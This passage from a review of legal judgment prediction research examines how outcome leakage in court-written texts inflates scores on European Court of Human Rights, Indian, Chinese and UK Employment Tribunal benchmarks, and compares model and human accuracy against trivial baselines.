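Medvedeva and colleagues first considered length as an explanation. The final facts averaged about 2,000 words and the communicated cases about 1,800. They cut text from the middle of the final facts until the lengths roughly matched, and the support vector machine scored about as well as before, with 0.77 for 2018 and 0.83 for 2019. They infer that the ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts, which would be leakage. That may well be part of the explanation, but the check rules out only length as the cause.

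They also mention that a communicated case summarises the applicant's complaint. By the time of the judgment, the government has replied and the facts section covers its side too. If the lack of the government's side explains the gap, a forecasting program given both parties' papers could legitimately close some of it, because the government's observations exist before the decision. If the Court's wording explains the gap, earlier documents will not help.

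As a sign of the one-sidedness, they point out that every forecasting model did better on violations than on non-violations. Some of this gap arises because F1 tends to be higher for the more common outcome. On the 2019 cases, a coin toss would score about 0.54 for violations and 0.46 for non-violations, and H-BERT's gap is no wider, with scores of 0.67 and 0.61. The support vector machine's scores of 0.73 and 0.57 do suggest a lean towards predicting violations, so the evidence is mixed.

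The choice of labels may also have helped the programs. Some of the "no violation" cases were inadmissible applications, so their final facts must have come from admissibility decisions, while the facts of every violation came from a judgment. If the Court drafts these two kinds of document differently, a program can sort many cases by recognising the kind of document. Communicated cases are all the same kind of document, so they don't provide this clue.

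LEGAL-BERT's results make this plausible. Its 512-token input covers at most about a quarter of an average facts section, and Medvedeva and colleagues note that the opening generally deals with the procedure and the applicant, while the events behind the complaint tend to come later. LEGAL-BERT still scored 0.90 for 2019. The government's version of events is unlikely to have made that much difference so early in the text, but a stock opening could have. The support vector machine also relied on longer phrases in the final facts, where its 100 most important features averaged 2.5 words, compared with 1.4 in the communicated cases.

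In 2020, H-BERT found 92 percent of the non-violations but only 38 percent of the violations. It labelled about 365 of the 509 cases "no violation" when only 167 were. Medvedeva and colleagues treat the year as an unexplained anomaly. They checked the length, vocabulary and countries of the 2020 cases and found nothing unusual. They also report that the format of judgments had not changed, which weakens one possible explanation, that judgments had begun to resemble admissibility decisions.

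The experiment does not support the 2019 paper's view that the final facts are as good as facts from before the decision. It remains unclear how much of the gap comes from judges writing with the outcome in mind.

### JURI SAYS

The Groningen group also ran a public forecasting website, which COHUBICOL's October 2021 review *JURI SAYS* describes. Each month the system downloaded new documents, retrained a support vector machine on cases up to the previous month, and predicted the latest month's results from communicated cases. It also highlighted the sentences it associated most strongly with a violation or a non-violation.

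Medvedeva and colleagues put the system's accuracy at around 70 percent, while Medvedeva and McBride give 75 percent. COHUBICOL infers that the published evaluation used equal numbers of both outcomes, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate. The monthly scores on the website were based on the Court's real mix of cases and varied widely. They are hard to interpret without knowing the share of violations in each month.

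The site showed its prediction for a case only after the Court had published the judgment. The method did not need the judgment to make a prediction, but visitors could not check that the prediction came first, and applicants with pending cases could not look them up. COHUBICOL also questions the site's slogan that the system learns from its mistakes every month, because more data does not guarantee better predictions. The developers opposed using such systems to make judicial decisions where human rights are at stake.

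### The survey of 171 papers

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claim to predict court decisions. Of these, 78 dealt with Chinese courts and at least 27 with the Strasbourg court. They checked whether the test material would have been available to a user before the decision. Only 12 papers met this condition, and seven of those used text. Another three might have met it, but their data were private. The 12 papers cover nine courts and report scores of 56 to 79 percent, while many papers in the wider field report more than 90 percent.

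Besides the Strasbourg forecasts, the seven text-based papers include several that use American filings and two that use lower-court decisions to predict the outcomes of appeals. The one on German tax law had an F1 score of 57 percent. Lower-court decisions are a promising source because they exist before the appeal, but many countries publish only some of them. Losing parties also choose whether to appeal, so a program trained on appeals may not work for everyone considering an appeal.

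The survey's criterion is sound, but its example of what happens when researchers switch to earlier documents is extreme. It cites H-BERT's 2019 result, a fall from 0.92 to 0.64, which was the model's widest gap in five years. From 2016 to 2018, H-BERT lost 16 to 18 points and the support vector machine lost 11 to 13.

Medvedeva and McBride accept judgments as training data, but they require that the test set contain nothing derived from the judgments the program is predicting. A developer could therefore train on the facts sections of thousands of judgments and test on communicated cases, a combination that the 2021 experiment did not try. They think the most dependable test is to collect documents from pending cases and then wait for the Court to decide.

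They end with a checklist for developers:

- Name the user, the purpose of the system and the stage of proceedings at which someone would use it.
- Check that the test data match what this user would have at that stage.
- Decide whether the user needs an explanation, and of what kind.
- Identify who might benefit or suffer, including from wrong predictions, and how the system might affect the law more widely.

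A tool for people considering an application to Strasbourg would not satisfy the second item if its developers tested it on communicated cases, because the Court writes those documents after it receives the application. A law firm might instead want to enter its written submissions, and would need a tool tested on submissions.

The survey soon became an example in a wider debate about leakage. In *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) compare the problem to teaching to the test. They describe most of the papers as using judgment text that includes the verdict, which gives the program the answers. This overstates the survey's finding. Its main criticism is of the use of facts sections, which typically do not state the verdict, though the court wrote them knowing the outcome.

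Kapoor and colleagues give four reasons why real forecasts score low: the available documents may leave out part of the context, judges interpret arguments differently, each jurisdiction supplies limited data, and the law and the judges change. They contrast this with software at the US Social Security Administration that checks benefits decisions for mistakes, such as failing to address a medical claim that the applicant made. The application and the decision contain everything needed for that check. Kapoor and colleagues would accept a well-tested predictor that warns lawyers about common errors in their briefs, provided the lawyers could ignore it, but they reject using one to make decisions or to give final recommendations to whoever decides.

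### Large language models

If missing information limits the forecasts, a better model should improve them only up to a point. The 2021 results fit this, since the BERT models did no better than the support vector machine. But the best score has since risen. In a master's thesis, *Forecasting the European Courts of Human Rights’ Decisions*, Fernandes (2025) used communicated cases from the 2021 dataset. Fernandes had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise each case, then fine-tuned the same model on the summaries and their outcomes. With only 200 training cases, the model correctly predicted 73 percent of 518 more recent cases, with a macro-F1 of 0.72. Always answering "violation" would have been right 61 percent of the time.

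Some of the improvement may come from judgments in GPT-4o's training text, since the Court had decided all of these cases by 2019 and OpenAI released the model in 2024. Before fine-tuning, however, GPT-4o got only 58 percent right from the summaries and 56 percent from the full texts, on 50 cases with equal numbers of both outcomes. A model that could readily recall the outcomes should have done better, although 50 cases is a small sample and fine-tuning might have made such knowledge easier to use.

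The training data had a different flaw. Fernandes reports that the violation judgments date only from 2016 onwards, while the dataset as a whole goes back to 2006, probably because Medvedeva and colleagues had balanced it by removing older violations. A program could therefore tell violations from non-violations in many of the training cases by signs of their age, which would not help with a test set of recent cases. If this affected the forecasts, it probably made them worse.

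Fernandes proposes using the model to sort new applications. The thesis does not test that use, because its texts are summaries the Court wrote later, although Fernandes describes them as petitions available at filing. The thesis also aims to detect more than 70 percent of violations, but always answering "violation" would detect all of them. The model also recognised 67 percent of the non-violations, which is better evidence in its favour.

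Other researchers have continued to use finished judgments. *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction* (2024) lists as a limitation that the statements of facts are typically not final until the outcome is known. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, call their task "forecasting" but also take the facts from judgments. They gave GPT-5.4 a list of the precedents that the Court later cited in its reasoning.

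They chose recent cases on freedom of expression because they had found in early trials that models memorise cases, especially famous ones. Even so, about half of their cases could have been in GPT-5.4's training data. The model got 17 of the 22 evaluated cases right with two of the prompts and 18 with another. Always answering "violation" would also have got 17 right. The sample is too small to distinguish a moderately good predictor from this trivial rule. OpenAI had also released a successor to the model before the project ended.

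Raina and colleagues focused more on the reasoning. Three law students compared the model's analyses with the Court's and generally rated them well, but the ratings for thoroughness barely correlated with whether the prediction was right (0.08). In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4's analysis described the restriction's legal basis as doubtful. The Court accepted the legal basis, noting that the parties did not dispute it. Their agreement was in the written submissions, not the facts section, so the lawyers in the case would have known about it before the judgment, but the model did not have it.

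## Large benchmarks built from Indian and Chinese judgments

Indian and Chinese courts publish far more judgments than the Strasbourg court, and researchers have turned them into benchmarks, shared datasets on which different teams can test models and compare scores. The text nearly always comes from finished judgments, so in their survey Medvedeva and McBride do not accept these benchmarks as tests of forecasting. How much the text reveals about the outcome varies a lot, and it does so most plainly in the Indian data.

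### Indian appeals with only the ending removed

*ILDC for CJPE* (Malik, Sanjay and colleagues, 2021) released the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC), which contains 34,816 Supreme Court of India judgments in English from 1947 to April 2020. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) still describes it as the standard benchmark for Indian legal text. The task is to predict whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. A judgment that covers several appeals is labelled "accepted" if the court accepted any of them. The 1,517 test cases are split almost evenly between the two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time.

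Malik and colleagues deleted the closing passage in which the court announces its decision. They also removed the judges' names, because lawyers had told them that a judge's identity can be a strong clue to the outcome. But they kept the court's reasoning, arguing that facts alone do not settle an appeal, since judges also consider the lower court's ruling, the parties' arguments, statutes and precedents. That is true, but a judgment also contains the court's replies to those arguments.

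The average judgment has about 3,200 tokens, but BERT can take only 512. Malik and colleagues therefore tried different parts of the text as input. They also tried XLNet, which is a similar language model, and a version of XLNet that processes the whole judgment in overlapping chunks.

| Text | Model or reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | BERT | 58% |
| First 256 and last 256 tokens | BERT | 62% |
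| Last 512 tokens | BERT | 67% |
| Last 512 tokens | XLNet | 70% |
| Whole text, in chunks | XLNet with added layers | 78% |
| Whole text, 56 cases only | Five legal experts, on average | 94% |

The end of the judgment was the most useful part for prediction. BERT gained almost 10 points when it received the last 512 tokens instead of the first 512, far more than chance would explain with this many cases. When Malik and colleagues hid one chunk at a time from their best model, its confidence generally fell most when the hidden chunk came from the end. They attribute this to the last part of a judgment usually containing the main information and the rationale for the decision.

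The following invented passage shows why that matters. A tenant has appealed against an order to pay a higher rent, and near the end of the judgment the court writes:

> The High Court treated the tenant's silence as consent to the increase. We cannot agree. The Act requires written consent, and counsel for the landlord has shown us none. The demand for arrears therefore has no basis.

The next sentence would be "The appeal is allowed", and ILDC's developers would delete it. But anyone who knows the tenant appealed can already tell who won. A program could even predict outcomes well without using any rent law, by learning that "we cannot agree" often follows a description of the lower court's view when an appeal succeeds.

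The legal experts, a law professor and students, read the same kind of text, so their 94 percent does not measure how well lawyers forecast appeals. Some of their mistakes were clearly misreadings. In one case, the court explained why it had allowed an earlier appeal, and two experts marked the case as accepted, but the court was rejecting a request to review that earlier decision. In another, the court held that an illegitimate son could inherit the second half of his father's estate. One expert assumed that the son had appealed, but the appellant was contesting the son's claim.

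The students in Mumford and colleagues' study, who saw only the facts sections of Strasbourg cases, scored 51 percent, 43 points below the Indian experts. The courts and the readers were different, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless the Indian experts owed much of their accuracy to reading the court's reasoning.

Malik and colleagues split the cases at random, as the 2016 Strasbourg study did. They argue that a system suited only to current law would be out of date before anyone could use it widely. That is a good reason to want a model that copes with legal change, but a random split does not test whether a model can do so.

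### Indian facts without the reasoning

*TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) describes a dataset that leaves out the courts' reasoning. Ten law students marked the passages that stated facts in judgments of the Supreme Court and the High Courts. XLNet again did best, predicting 61 percent of 2,389 test cases correctly from these passages, with a macro-F1 of 0.61. Always answering "rejected" would have been right 52 percent of the time. FactLegalLlama, a language model fine-tuned for this task, did worse, with a macro-F1 of 0.50 to 0.53.

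XLNet's best accuracy is therefore 17 points lower than on ILDC, and its lead over a trivial rule shrinks from about 28 points to 8. The two datasets contain different cases, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole drop. But BERT's 58 percent on the opening of ILDC judgments, where a court normally sets out the background, also suggests that models predict less accurately without the court's reasoning.

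Even 61 percent may be too optimistic for someone with a pending appeal, because the courts wrote these facts for finished judgments and the students had to pick out the factual passages that significantly influenced the outcome. A lawyer preparing an appeal does not know which facts those will be. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* nevertheless presents the task as similar to forming an early view of a case, before hearing all the arguments.

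XLNet reached 81 percent on a second set of cases, which seems to contradict the low scores. A legal search website had automatically divided these judgments into facts and other parts. The same trained model got only 58 percent on the passages that the students had marked. The developers warn that the automatic labels are unreliable, so some reasoning may have been labeled as facts. Closely related judgments may also have been in both the training and test sets. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right, but the 81 percent is not good evidence that the facts alone are enough to predict a judgment.

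Other researchers have tried to make the input more realistic by adding law to the facts. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) supplied the statutes and precedents mentioned in the judgment, and *NyayaRAG* (2025) gives the model retrieved material. Taking citations from the judgment could also leak the outcome, because a court may choose its citations to support the result it has reached.

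Scores on Indian benchmarks keep rising. *Falkor-IRAC* reports an F1 of about 90 percent for INLegalLlama, a language model with extra training on Indian legal documents. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (2024), which introduced a dataset called PredEx, again defines the task as predicting from the "case proceedings", and *Vichara* uses 3,044 appeals from PredEx and the 56 cases that ILDC's experts read. Higher scores on such data are little evidence of better forecasting unless the input leaves out the court's reasoning.

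### Articles, charges and prison terms in China

*CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), the best-known Chinese benchmark, contains 2,676,075 criminal cases from the website where China's Supreme People's Court publishes judgments. The model receives the facts section, without the court's reasoning, and has to predict the applicable article of the criminal law, the charge and the prison term. Xiao and colleagues kept only cases with a single defendant and dropped charges that appeared fewer than 30 times, such as insulting the national flag.

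In the first tests, a fairly simple neural network was 97.6 percent accurate for both the article and the charge. This accuracy mostly reflects its performance on common charges, because the ten most common cover 79 percent of the cases. When each charge counted equally, the network found only 21 percent of the cases on average, so it missed most cases with rare charges.

*Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition that followed. The organisers tested the entries on 35,922 judgments that they collected after the teams had finalised their models, so no team could have trained on them. The best entry at predicting charges scored an F1 of 0.96 across all cases and a macro-F1 of 0.84. The same entry scored 0.96 and 0.78 at predicting the law article.

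The best score for prison terms was 77.7 out of 100, but this does not mean that the entry got 78 percent of sentences right. The organisers measured the distance between the true term t and the predicted term p, both in months, as

d = |log(t + 1) − log(p + 1)|

and gave full marks for a distance up to 0.2, 0.8 marks up to 0.4, and so on down to zero above 1. With natural logarithms, if the true sentence was 12 months, any answer from 10 to 14 months got full marks. An answer of 18 months got 0.8, and 24 months, double the real sentence, still got 0.4.

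Researchers now usually sort prison terms into ten bands, as *VERDICT* (2026) does, and count an answer as correct only if it falls in the right band. The table below compares the 2018 network with three sets of results from 2026. *LegalEvolver* (2026) gives scores for several existing models, including BERT and Alibaba's Qwen-Max. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on prison terms. For *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) collected 101,544 newer cases and had several copies of GPT-4o play judges, an assistant, a lawyer and the defendant.

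| Study | Data | Model | Law article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2018 | CAIL2018 | Simple neural network | 97.6% | 97.6% | 78.2% |
| *LegalEvolver*, 2026 | CAIL2018 | BERT | 80.6% | 76.4% | 19.2% |
| *LegalEvolver*, 2026 | CAIL2018 | Qwen-Max | 78.8% | 76.4% | 10.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | CAIL2018, filtered | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with legal search | – | – | 46.2% |
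| Kang and colleagues, 2026 | Cases from 2014 to early 2024 | GPT-4o in several roles | 87.2% | 88.2% | 40.9% |

Researchers select and divide the cases differently, so the fall in scores since 2018 does not show that models have got worse. Kang and colleagues, for example, balanced the categories, so a model could gain less by favouring common charges. Even scores from the same year and the same benchmark are hard to compare. BERT got 19 percent of prison terms right in *LegalEvolver* and 42 percent in Chen and colleagues' tests. In all of these studies, however, the prison term is much harder to predict than the article or the charge.

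### Why the charge is easy and the sentence is hard

An example from Chen and colleagues explains most of this difference. In September 2021, in Hunan province, a man called Deng "defrauded" another man of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own some timber. The model receives this description and should predict the charge of fraud. The charge then identifies the relevant article, Article 266, which covers fraud.

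By the time a court writes such a sentence, it has answered the difficult questions about guilt. The prosecutor has chosen a charge, and the court has decided that Deng made the claim, that it was false and that the victim lost money because of it. The court also has to mention the deception because it is an element of fraud. The model therefore needs to match a description to a legal category that probably shaped the description. Some categories are still easy to confuse, such as theft and robbery, and rare charges offer few examples to learn from.

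The sentence depends on more than the facts. Article 266 allows up to three years in prison if the amount is "large" and three to ten years if it is "huge". It does not specify which applies to 50,000 yuan, but the Hunan High Court's sentencing rules class that amount as huge. Deng had also confessed, repaid the victim and been forgiven by them. The court gave him three years. An older system that relied mainly on statutes and past cases suggested one to two years, because it lacked the Hunan threshold.

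Developers can supply some of this missing information. Chen and colleagues let their model search statutes, law books, past judgments and sentencing guidelines, and rewarded it during training for identifying the factors that affect a sentence. It chose the right band 46 percent of the time, but a linear support vector machine reached 42 percent on the same cases. Much of the remaining difficulty may come from judges' discretion, since the rules do not set exactly how many months a victim's forgiveness should take off a sentence.

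*PL-CA* (2025) points out that Chinese criminal case descriptions often include the prosecution's recommended sentence, and a model can score well by copying it. The recommendation isn't necessarily leakage, because the prosecution makes it before the court decides, and a defence lawyer would want to use it in a forecast. But a model that receives the recommendation should have to predict more accurately than a rule that simply repeats it.

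### Data without acquittals

The charge label in CAIL2018 is the crime of which the court convicted the defendant, so "not guilty" is not a possible answer. Training on these cases teaches a model which crime fits a set of facts, but not how to judge whether the prosecution has proved its case.

Adding the acquittals would only partly help, because Chinese courts acquit very few defendants. If a court convicted 999 of every 1,000 people it tried, always answering "guilty" would be 99.9 percent accurate, and a dataset of 100,000 trials would contain only about 100 acquittals to learn from. Defendants also could not use a model's high accuracy to determine whether their own case was one of the exceptions. *PROSE* (2026) uses the term "guilty bias" for this kind of tendency to predict guilt and proposes a way to reduce it.

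Following an earlier study, Chen and colleagues removed other unusual outcomes (death sentences, life sentences and cases with no prison term) and cases with several charges. This makes it easier to compare models on ordinary prison sentences, but a defendant does not know beforehand whether the court will impose one.

### Predicting the facts from the evidence

All the scores so far depend on facts a court has already found. In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) divide a trial into two tasks. The judge first decides what happened, based on the evidence, and then applies the law. They argue that most studies skip the first task, and they built a benchmark, LFPBench, to test how well models perform it.

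LFPBench contains 657 Chinese civil cases of ten kinds, including unpaid wages, inheritance, leases and personal injury. For each case it lists the plaintiff's claims, the evidence from each side, the facts the court found and the result of each claim. The model must predict whether the court fully supported, partly supported or rejected each of the 1,630 claims. A model that always predicted "fully supported" would be right 39 percent of the time.

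One of the cases concerns a restaurant tenant who owed rent. The tenant produced a closure notice and a chat record to show that the restaurant had closed on 31 May 2023. The landlord presented evidence that the tenant had still not left by 7 July. The court accepted the later date and found that the tenant owed rent for June. A model that is given the facts as the court found them does not have to resolve this conflict.

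Liu and colleagues tested each model in three ways, giving it the claims with the evidence alone, with the evidence and its own prediction of the facts, or with the facts the court had found.

| Model | Evidence alone | Evidence and predicted facts | Court's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Average of four general models | 46.7% | 48.2% | 50.5% |
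| Average of two legal models | 33.2% | 29.5% | 32.7% |

The general models scored 3.7 points lower on average when they used evidence instead of the court's facts, and predicting the facts first recovered 1.4 of those points. Liu and colleagues describe this as closing 38.5 percent of the gap, which is correct but makes a small gain look large. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points, or about 13 claims. The two models with special legal training did worse when they predicted the facts first, though they were weak on every version of the task.

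The predicted facts helped most when the defendant had submitted no evidence, raising the general models' average from 51.6 to 54.4 percent. They helped less when both sides had submitted evidence, which is when a litigant would most need help predicting what the court will find. In those cases the average rose only from 43.6 to 44.1 percent, and GPT-4o became slightly less accurate.

The models' predictions also changed with the order of the evidence, which should not matter. Liu and colleagues took the cases with evidence from both sides and changed only that order. When the plaintiff's evidence came last, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose everything in 1.8 percent of cases. When the defendant's evidence came last, it predicted this in 18.4 percent of cases, close to the true rate of 17.2 percent, and its accuracy rose from 40 to 50 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy also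 rose, from 42 to 49 percent, although it predicted total losses about equally often in both orders. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models generally favour whichever side comes last, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

As the plaintiff's lead in number of exhibits grew, the models also tended to predict more complete wins than the courts had awarded. Ten receipts may prove less than one signed contract, so a tool with this bias could encourage a plaintiff who has many exhibits but a weak case.

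That risk is greater because the models' predictions were already too favourable to plaintiffs. With predicted facts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 85 percent of claims in cases the plaintiff won completely, but on only 43 percent in cases the plaintiff lost completely. People deciding whether to sue would benefit most from a warning when they would lose completely.

LFPBench comes closer than CAIL2018 to testing forecasting, but it does not fully do so, because Liu and colleagues extracted the evidence from published judgments, where the court had already summarised it. They also excluded cases with vague descriptions, and they acknowledge that the summaries may omit details of the original evidence. Even with the court's own facts, the best model got only 56 percent of claims right, which suggests that finding the facts is only part of the problem. A model may correctly work out that a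 tenant owes money and still fail to predict whether the court will award the full amount.

### Disputes in the words of non-lawyers

A person without a lawyer may not know which evidence or facts to mention. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LexPilot* with eight law students and eight students from other fields. Each student studied the claims and facts of a real case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as the plaintiff. The law students included 87 percent of the details that experts considered important to the dispute. The others included 68 percent, although their messages were nearly as long. The study was small, and people remember their own disputes better than a page they have just read, but they may still not know which details matter legally.

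Zhang and colleagues then built a benchmark from 432 Chinese civil judgments. For each case they generated two conversations between a client and a lawyer, one with the important details and one without, and two legal experts checked them. The models had to predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score, quadratic weighted kappa, measures agreement with the court:

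κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Mistaking "supported" for "dismissed" counts four times as much as mistaking a label for the one next to it.

| Model | Details missing | After asking questions | Complete details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
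| Average of all ten models | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

In the middle column, the model could ask up to three rounds of questions of another language model that played the client. This helped eight of the ten models, but on average their scores were still 24 percent lower than with complete details. The effect depended heavily on which questions the model asked. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.43 to 0.56 when its questions brought out the missing facts, but fell to 0.39 when they didn't.

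Without special instructions to ask questions, models rarely told the user that something important was missing. In a preliminary test of three models, they did so in 4 to 7 percent of answers and simply predicted the result in 34 to 41 percent.

The complete conversations still have the benefit of hindsight, because Zhang and colleagues identified the important details from the disputed points the court discussed in its reasoning. A real client and lawyer would have to guess these points before the judgment. The incomplete conversations are artificial in the opposite way, because the experts made sure that the missing details prevented a firm conclusion. The gap between the two probably overstates the difference between a typical layperson's account and a good lawyer's, but it shows how much a prediction can depend on facts the user fails to mention.

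### The case for these benchmarks

The benchmarks are easier to defend as tests of reading. To classify an ILDC judgment, a model has to track who appealed, whose argument the court is describing and whether the court agrees with it. Malik and colleagues found that standard models based on word frequencies did no better than guessing, even though the text included the court's reasoning. The experts' mistakes show that this reading can be difficult for people too. A model that does it well could help index old judgments or compile statistics on how often appeals succeed.

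CAIL2018 can similarly test whether a model can apply criminal law to settled facts, which is part of a judge's work. The input is realistic for checking finished judgments for mistakes, because the checker would have the court's facts. According to Chen and colleagues, judges already use as an aid tools that predict articles of law and charges.

This defence works only if the model reaches its answer by understanding the text, and accuracy alone cannot show that. Malik and colleagues therefore asked their experts to mark the sentences that justified each decision, and compared these with the sentences that most influenced their best model's predictions. On a measure of shared wording from 0 to 1, the model's overlap with the experts was 0.41 to 0.44, while the experts' overlap with one another was 0.61 to 0.87. The model often found the right answer without relying on the passages that lawyers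 considered decisive.

The defence also supports fewer uses than some developers have in mind. Exploration Lab, which maintains the ILDC task, says the aim is to help judges, not replace them. Malik and colleagues hope a system could reduce India's backlog by suggesting the outcomes of ongoing cases. But in an ongoing case the judge has not yet written the reasoning, which is the part of the text that helped their models most.

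## Measuring leakage in UK Employment Tribunal decisions

Medvedeva and colleagues could estimate how much a finished judgment helps a program predict the outcome because the Strasbourg court also publishes an earlier summary of many cases. The UK Employment Tribunal publishes nothing comparable, so Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues looked for leakage inside the judgments. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (July 2026), they listed phrases that seem to reveal the outcome, then measured how well a program predicted with only those phrases and without them.

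Shortcut learning is a general problem in machine learning in which a program scores well by using a pattern that has little to do with its intended task. For example, if summaries of lost cases often contain the words "failed to establish", a program can predict a loss whenever those words appear, without learning any employment law.

The tribunal hears disputes between workers and employers, such as those over unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. A worker (the claimant) starts a case with a standard form called the ET1, and the employer (the respondent) replies on a form called the ET3. Claimants pay no fee and can represent themselves, so a reliable forecast might help people who have no lawyer.

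### Summaries of about eighty words

The programs read short summaries rather than whole judgments. GPT-4 wrote these summaries for an earlier study, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024). That study started with 52,339 judgments and dropped most of those that were only a page long, many of which record that the claimant withdrew or the employer never responded. GPT-4 extracted the facts, claims, outcome and reasons from the remaining 19,090, and found enough information about the facts and claims for a prediction in 14,582 of them. The summaries of the facts average about 80 words.

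One example concerns a business adviser who claimed a redundancy payment. The summary states as a fact that he was made redundant and gives his age (70), complete years of service (eight) and weekly pay (£496). These are the figures a tribunal needs to calculate a redundancy payment. The summary does not state the outcome, but a reader might guess from these figures that the tribunal was about to make an award, and he did win. He could also have put the same figures on his claim form, so it is hard to say whether the summary leaks anything.

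Watson and colleagues describe the original prompt as designed to exclude statements of the outcome. The prompt Xie and colleagues published asks GPT-4 for the facts, the outcome and the reasons as separate items, but does not tell it to keep the outcome out of the facts.

The quality check did not look for leakage either. In *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek, 2024), a legal expert compared GPT-4's output with 260 judgments and accepted 94 percent of the facts sections. A section passed if it was correct and complete, and it could include events in the proceedings as well as events at work. A facts section that mentioned the claimant's withdrawal would therefore pass, although withdrawal counts as a loss and so mentioning it reveals the outcome. In October 2024, Steffek and Xie wrote in *How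 can we… use AI to predict the outcome of court cases?* that they had not yet explored whether judges' accounts of the facts hint at the decision.

### Predicting the result of a whole case

Xie and colleagues used models to classify each case as a win, loss or partial win for the claimant, or as "other", which covers results such as a purely procedural order. A legal expert read the full judgments in 1,371 test cases to establish the true outcomes. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law also predicted the outcomes, using the same summaries as the models.

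The main score was weighted F1, which counts each outcome in proportion to its number of cases, so rare outcomes matter much less than in macro-F1.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | F1 for "partly wins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "claimant loses" | 45% | 0.28 | 0 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 45% | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 62% | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, with two similar cases in the prompt | 54% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
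| Law PhD students, on average | 69% | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The first row follows from the mix of outcomes in the test set. T5, a language model from Google, scored best among the models partly because it almost never predicted a partial win. It correctly identified only 7 percent of the partial wins. GPT-4 was less accurate than T5 overall but slightly better than the students at identifying partial wins.

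The students agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (chance is 0). On the cases they had marked as hard to predict, their accuracy fell to 48 percent, compared with 54 percent for T5. Some of these cases were hard because the summaries left out things the tribunal knew. Xie and colleagues give the example of a claim that failed because the worker filed it too late, when the summary may not mention the date. A tribunal may also decide a dispute in stages, and a short summary may not make clear which stage the judgment deals with. For example, a claimant can win a judgment that they are disabled and later lose the discrimination claim.

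### Predicting each claim separately

A single judgment can uphold a claim for unpaid wages and reject one for discrimination. Watson and colleagues therefore predicted the outcome of each claim separately, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. The language model DeepSeek described each claim in about six words, such as "discrimination due to age". The program received this description with the summary of the case facts. Claims from the same case share a summary, so the program can only use their descriptions to predict different outcomes for them.

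Claimants won 39.5 percent of the claims and lost 48.8 percent. The rest were labelled "other", for example because the tribunal let the claim proceed to another hearing. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims from the judgments, and a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims. All claims from a judgment went into either the training set or the test set, so that no program was tested on facts from its training data.

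The best programs, including a linear model that used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases as features, reached a macro-F1 of 0.62. DeepSeek scored 0.47 with instructions alone and 0.54 with five examples added to the prompt. Two law PhD students who worked from the same descriptions and summaries scored about 0.51. Always answering "loss" would score about 0.22 on the overall mix of outcomes.

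It is odd that the models beat the students here, when students had beaten every model in the earlier study. Much of the reversal may come from the choice of score. When Xie and colleagues counted partial wins as wins, their students had a weighted F1 of 0.81. But they never correctly identified an "other" case, of which there were only 11, so their macro-F1 on the same predictions would be

(0.83 + 0.80 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.54

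which is close to the 0.51 in the newer study. "Other" is also much commoner among the claims than among the 2024 test cases, and the trained programs had thousands of examples of what the label covers, while the students had a page of guidance. Watson and colleagues themselves warn against treating the programs' lead as a sign of better legal reasoning.

### Claims with visible leakage

The two students also noted whether each text revealed the outcome. They marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims (about a quarter) as leaky, counting any claim that at least one of them flagged. All but one of the standard classifiers scored substantially higher on these claims than on the others. The exception was a linear model that used single words, which did about equally well on both. Watson and colleagues suggest that it could not detect longer giveaways such as "was unfairly dismissed".

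The gap suggests that programs use leaked outcomes, but claims with leaks may also be easier to predict for other reasons. For instance, a summary that mentions the tribunal striking out a claim may also describe a claimant who had stopped replying to letters. The other 839 claims may also contain leaks, because the annotators were told to check whether the text "explicitly" revealed the outcome and could have passed over subtler hints.

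### Three experiments with 200 phrases

To test the effect of leakage more directly, Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek mark which of the linear model's 5,000 phrases plausibly disclosed the result, without showing it the model's weights or the outcomes. It marked 200 phrases, or 4 percent. These phrases had large weights more often than the rest, which is consistent with the model relying on them.

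| Experiment | Phrases used in training | Phrases used in the test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | All | All | 0.623 |
| Only the listed phrases | Listed | Listed | 0.561 |
| Listed phrases removed at test time | All | Unlisted | 0.609 |
| Listed phrases removed before training | Unlisted | Unlisted | 0.616 |

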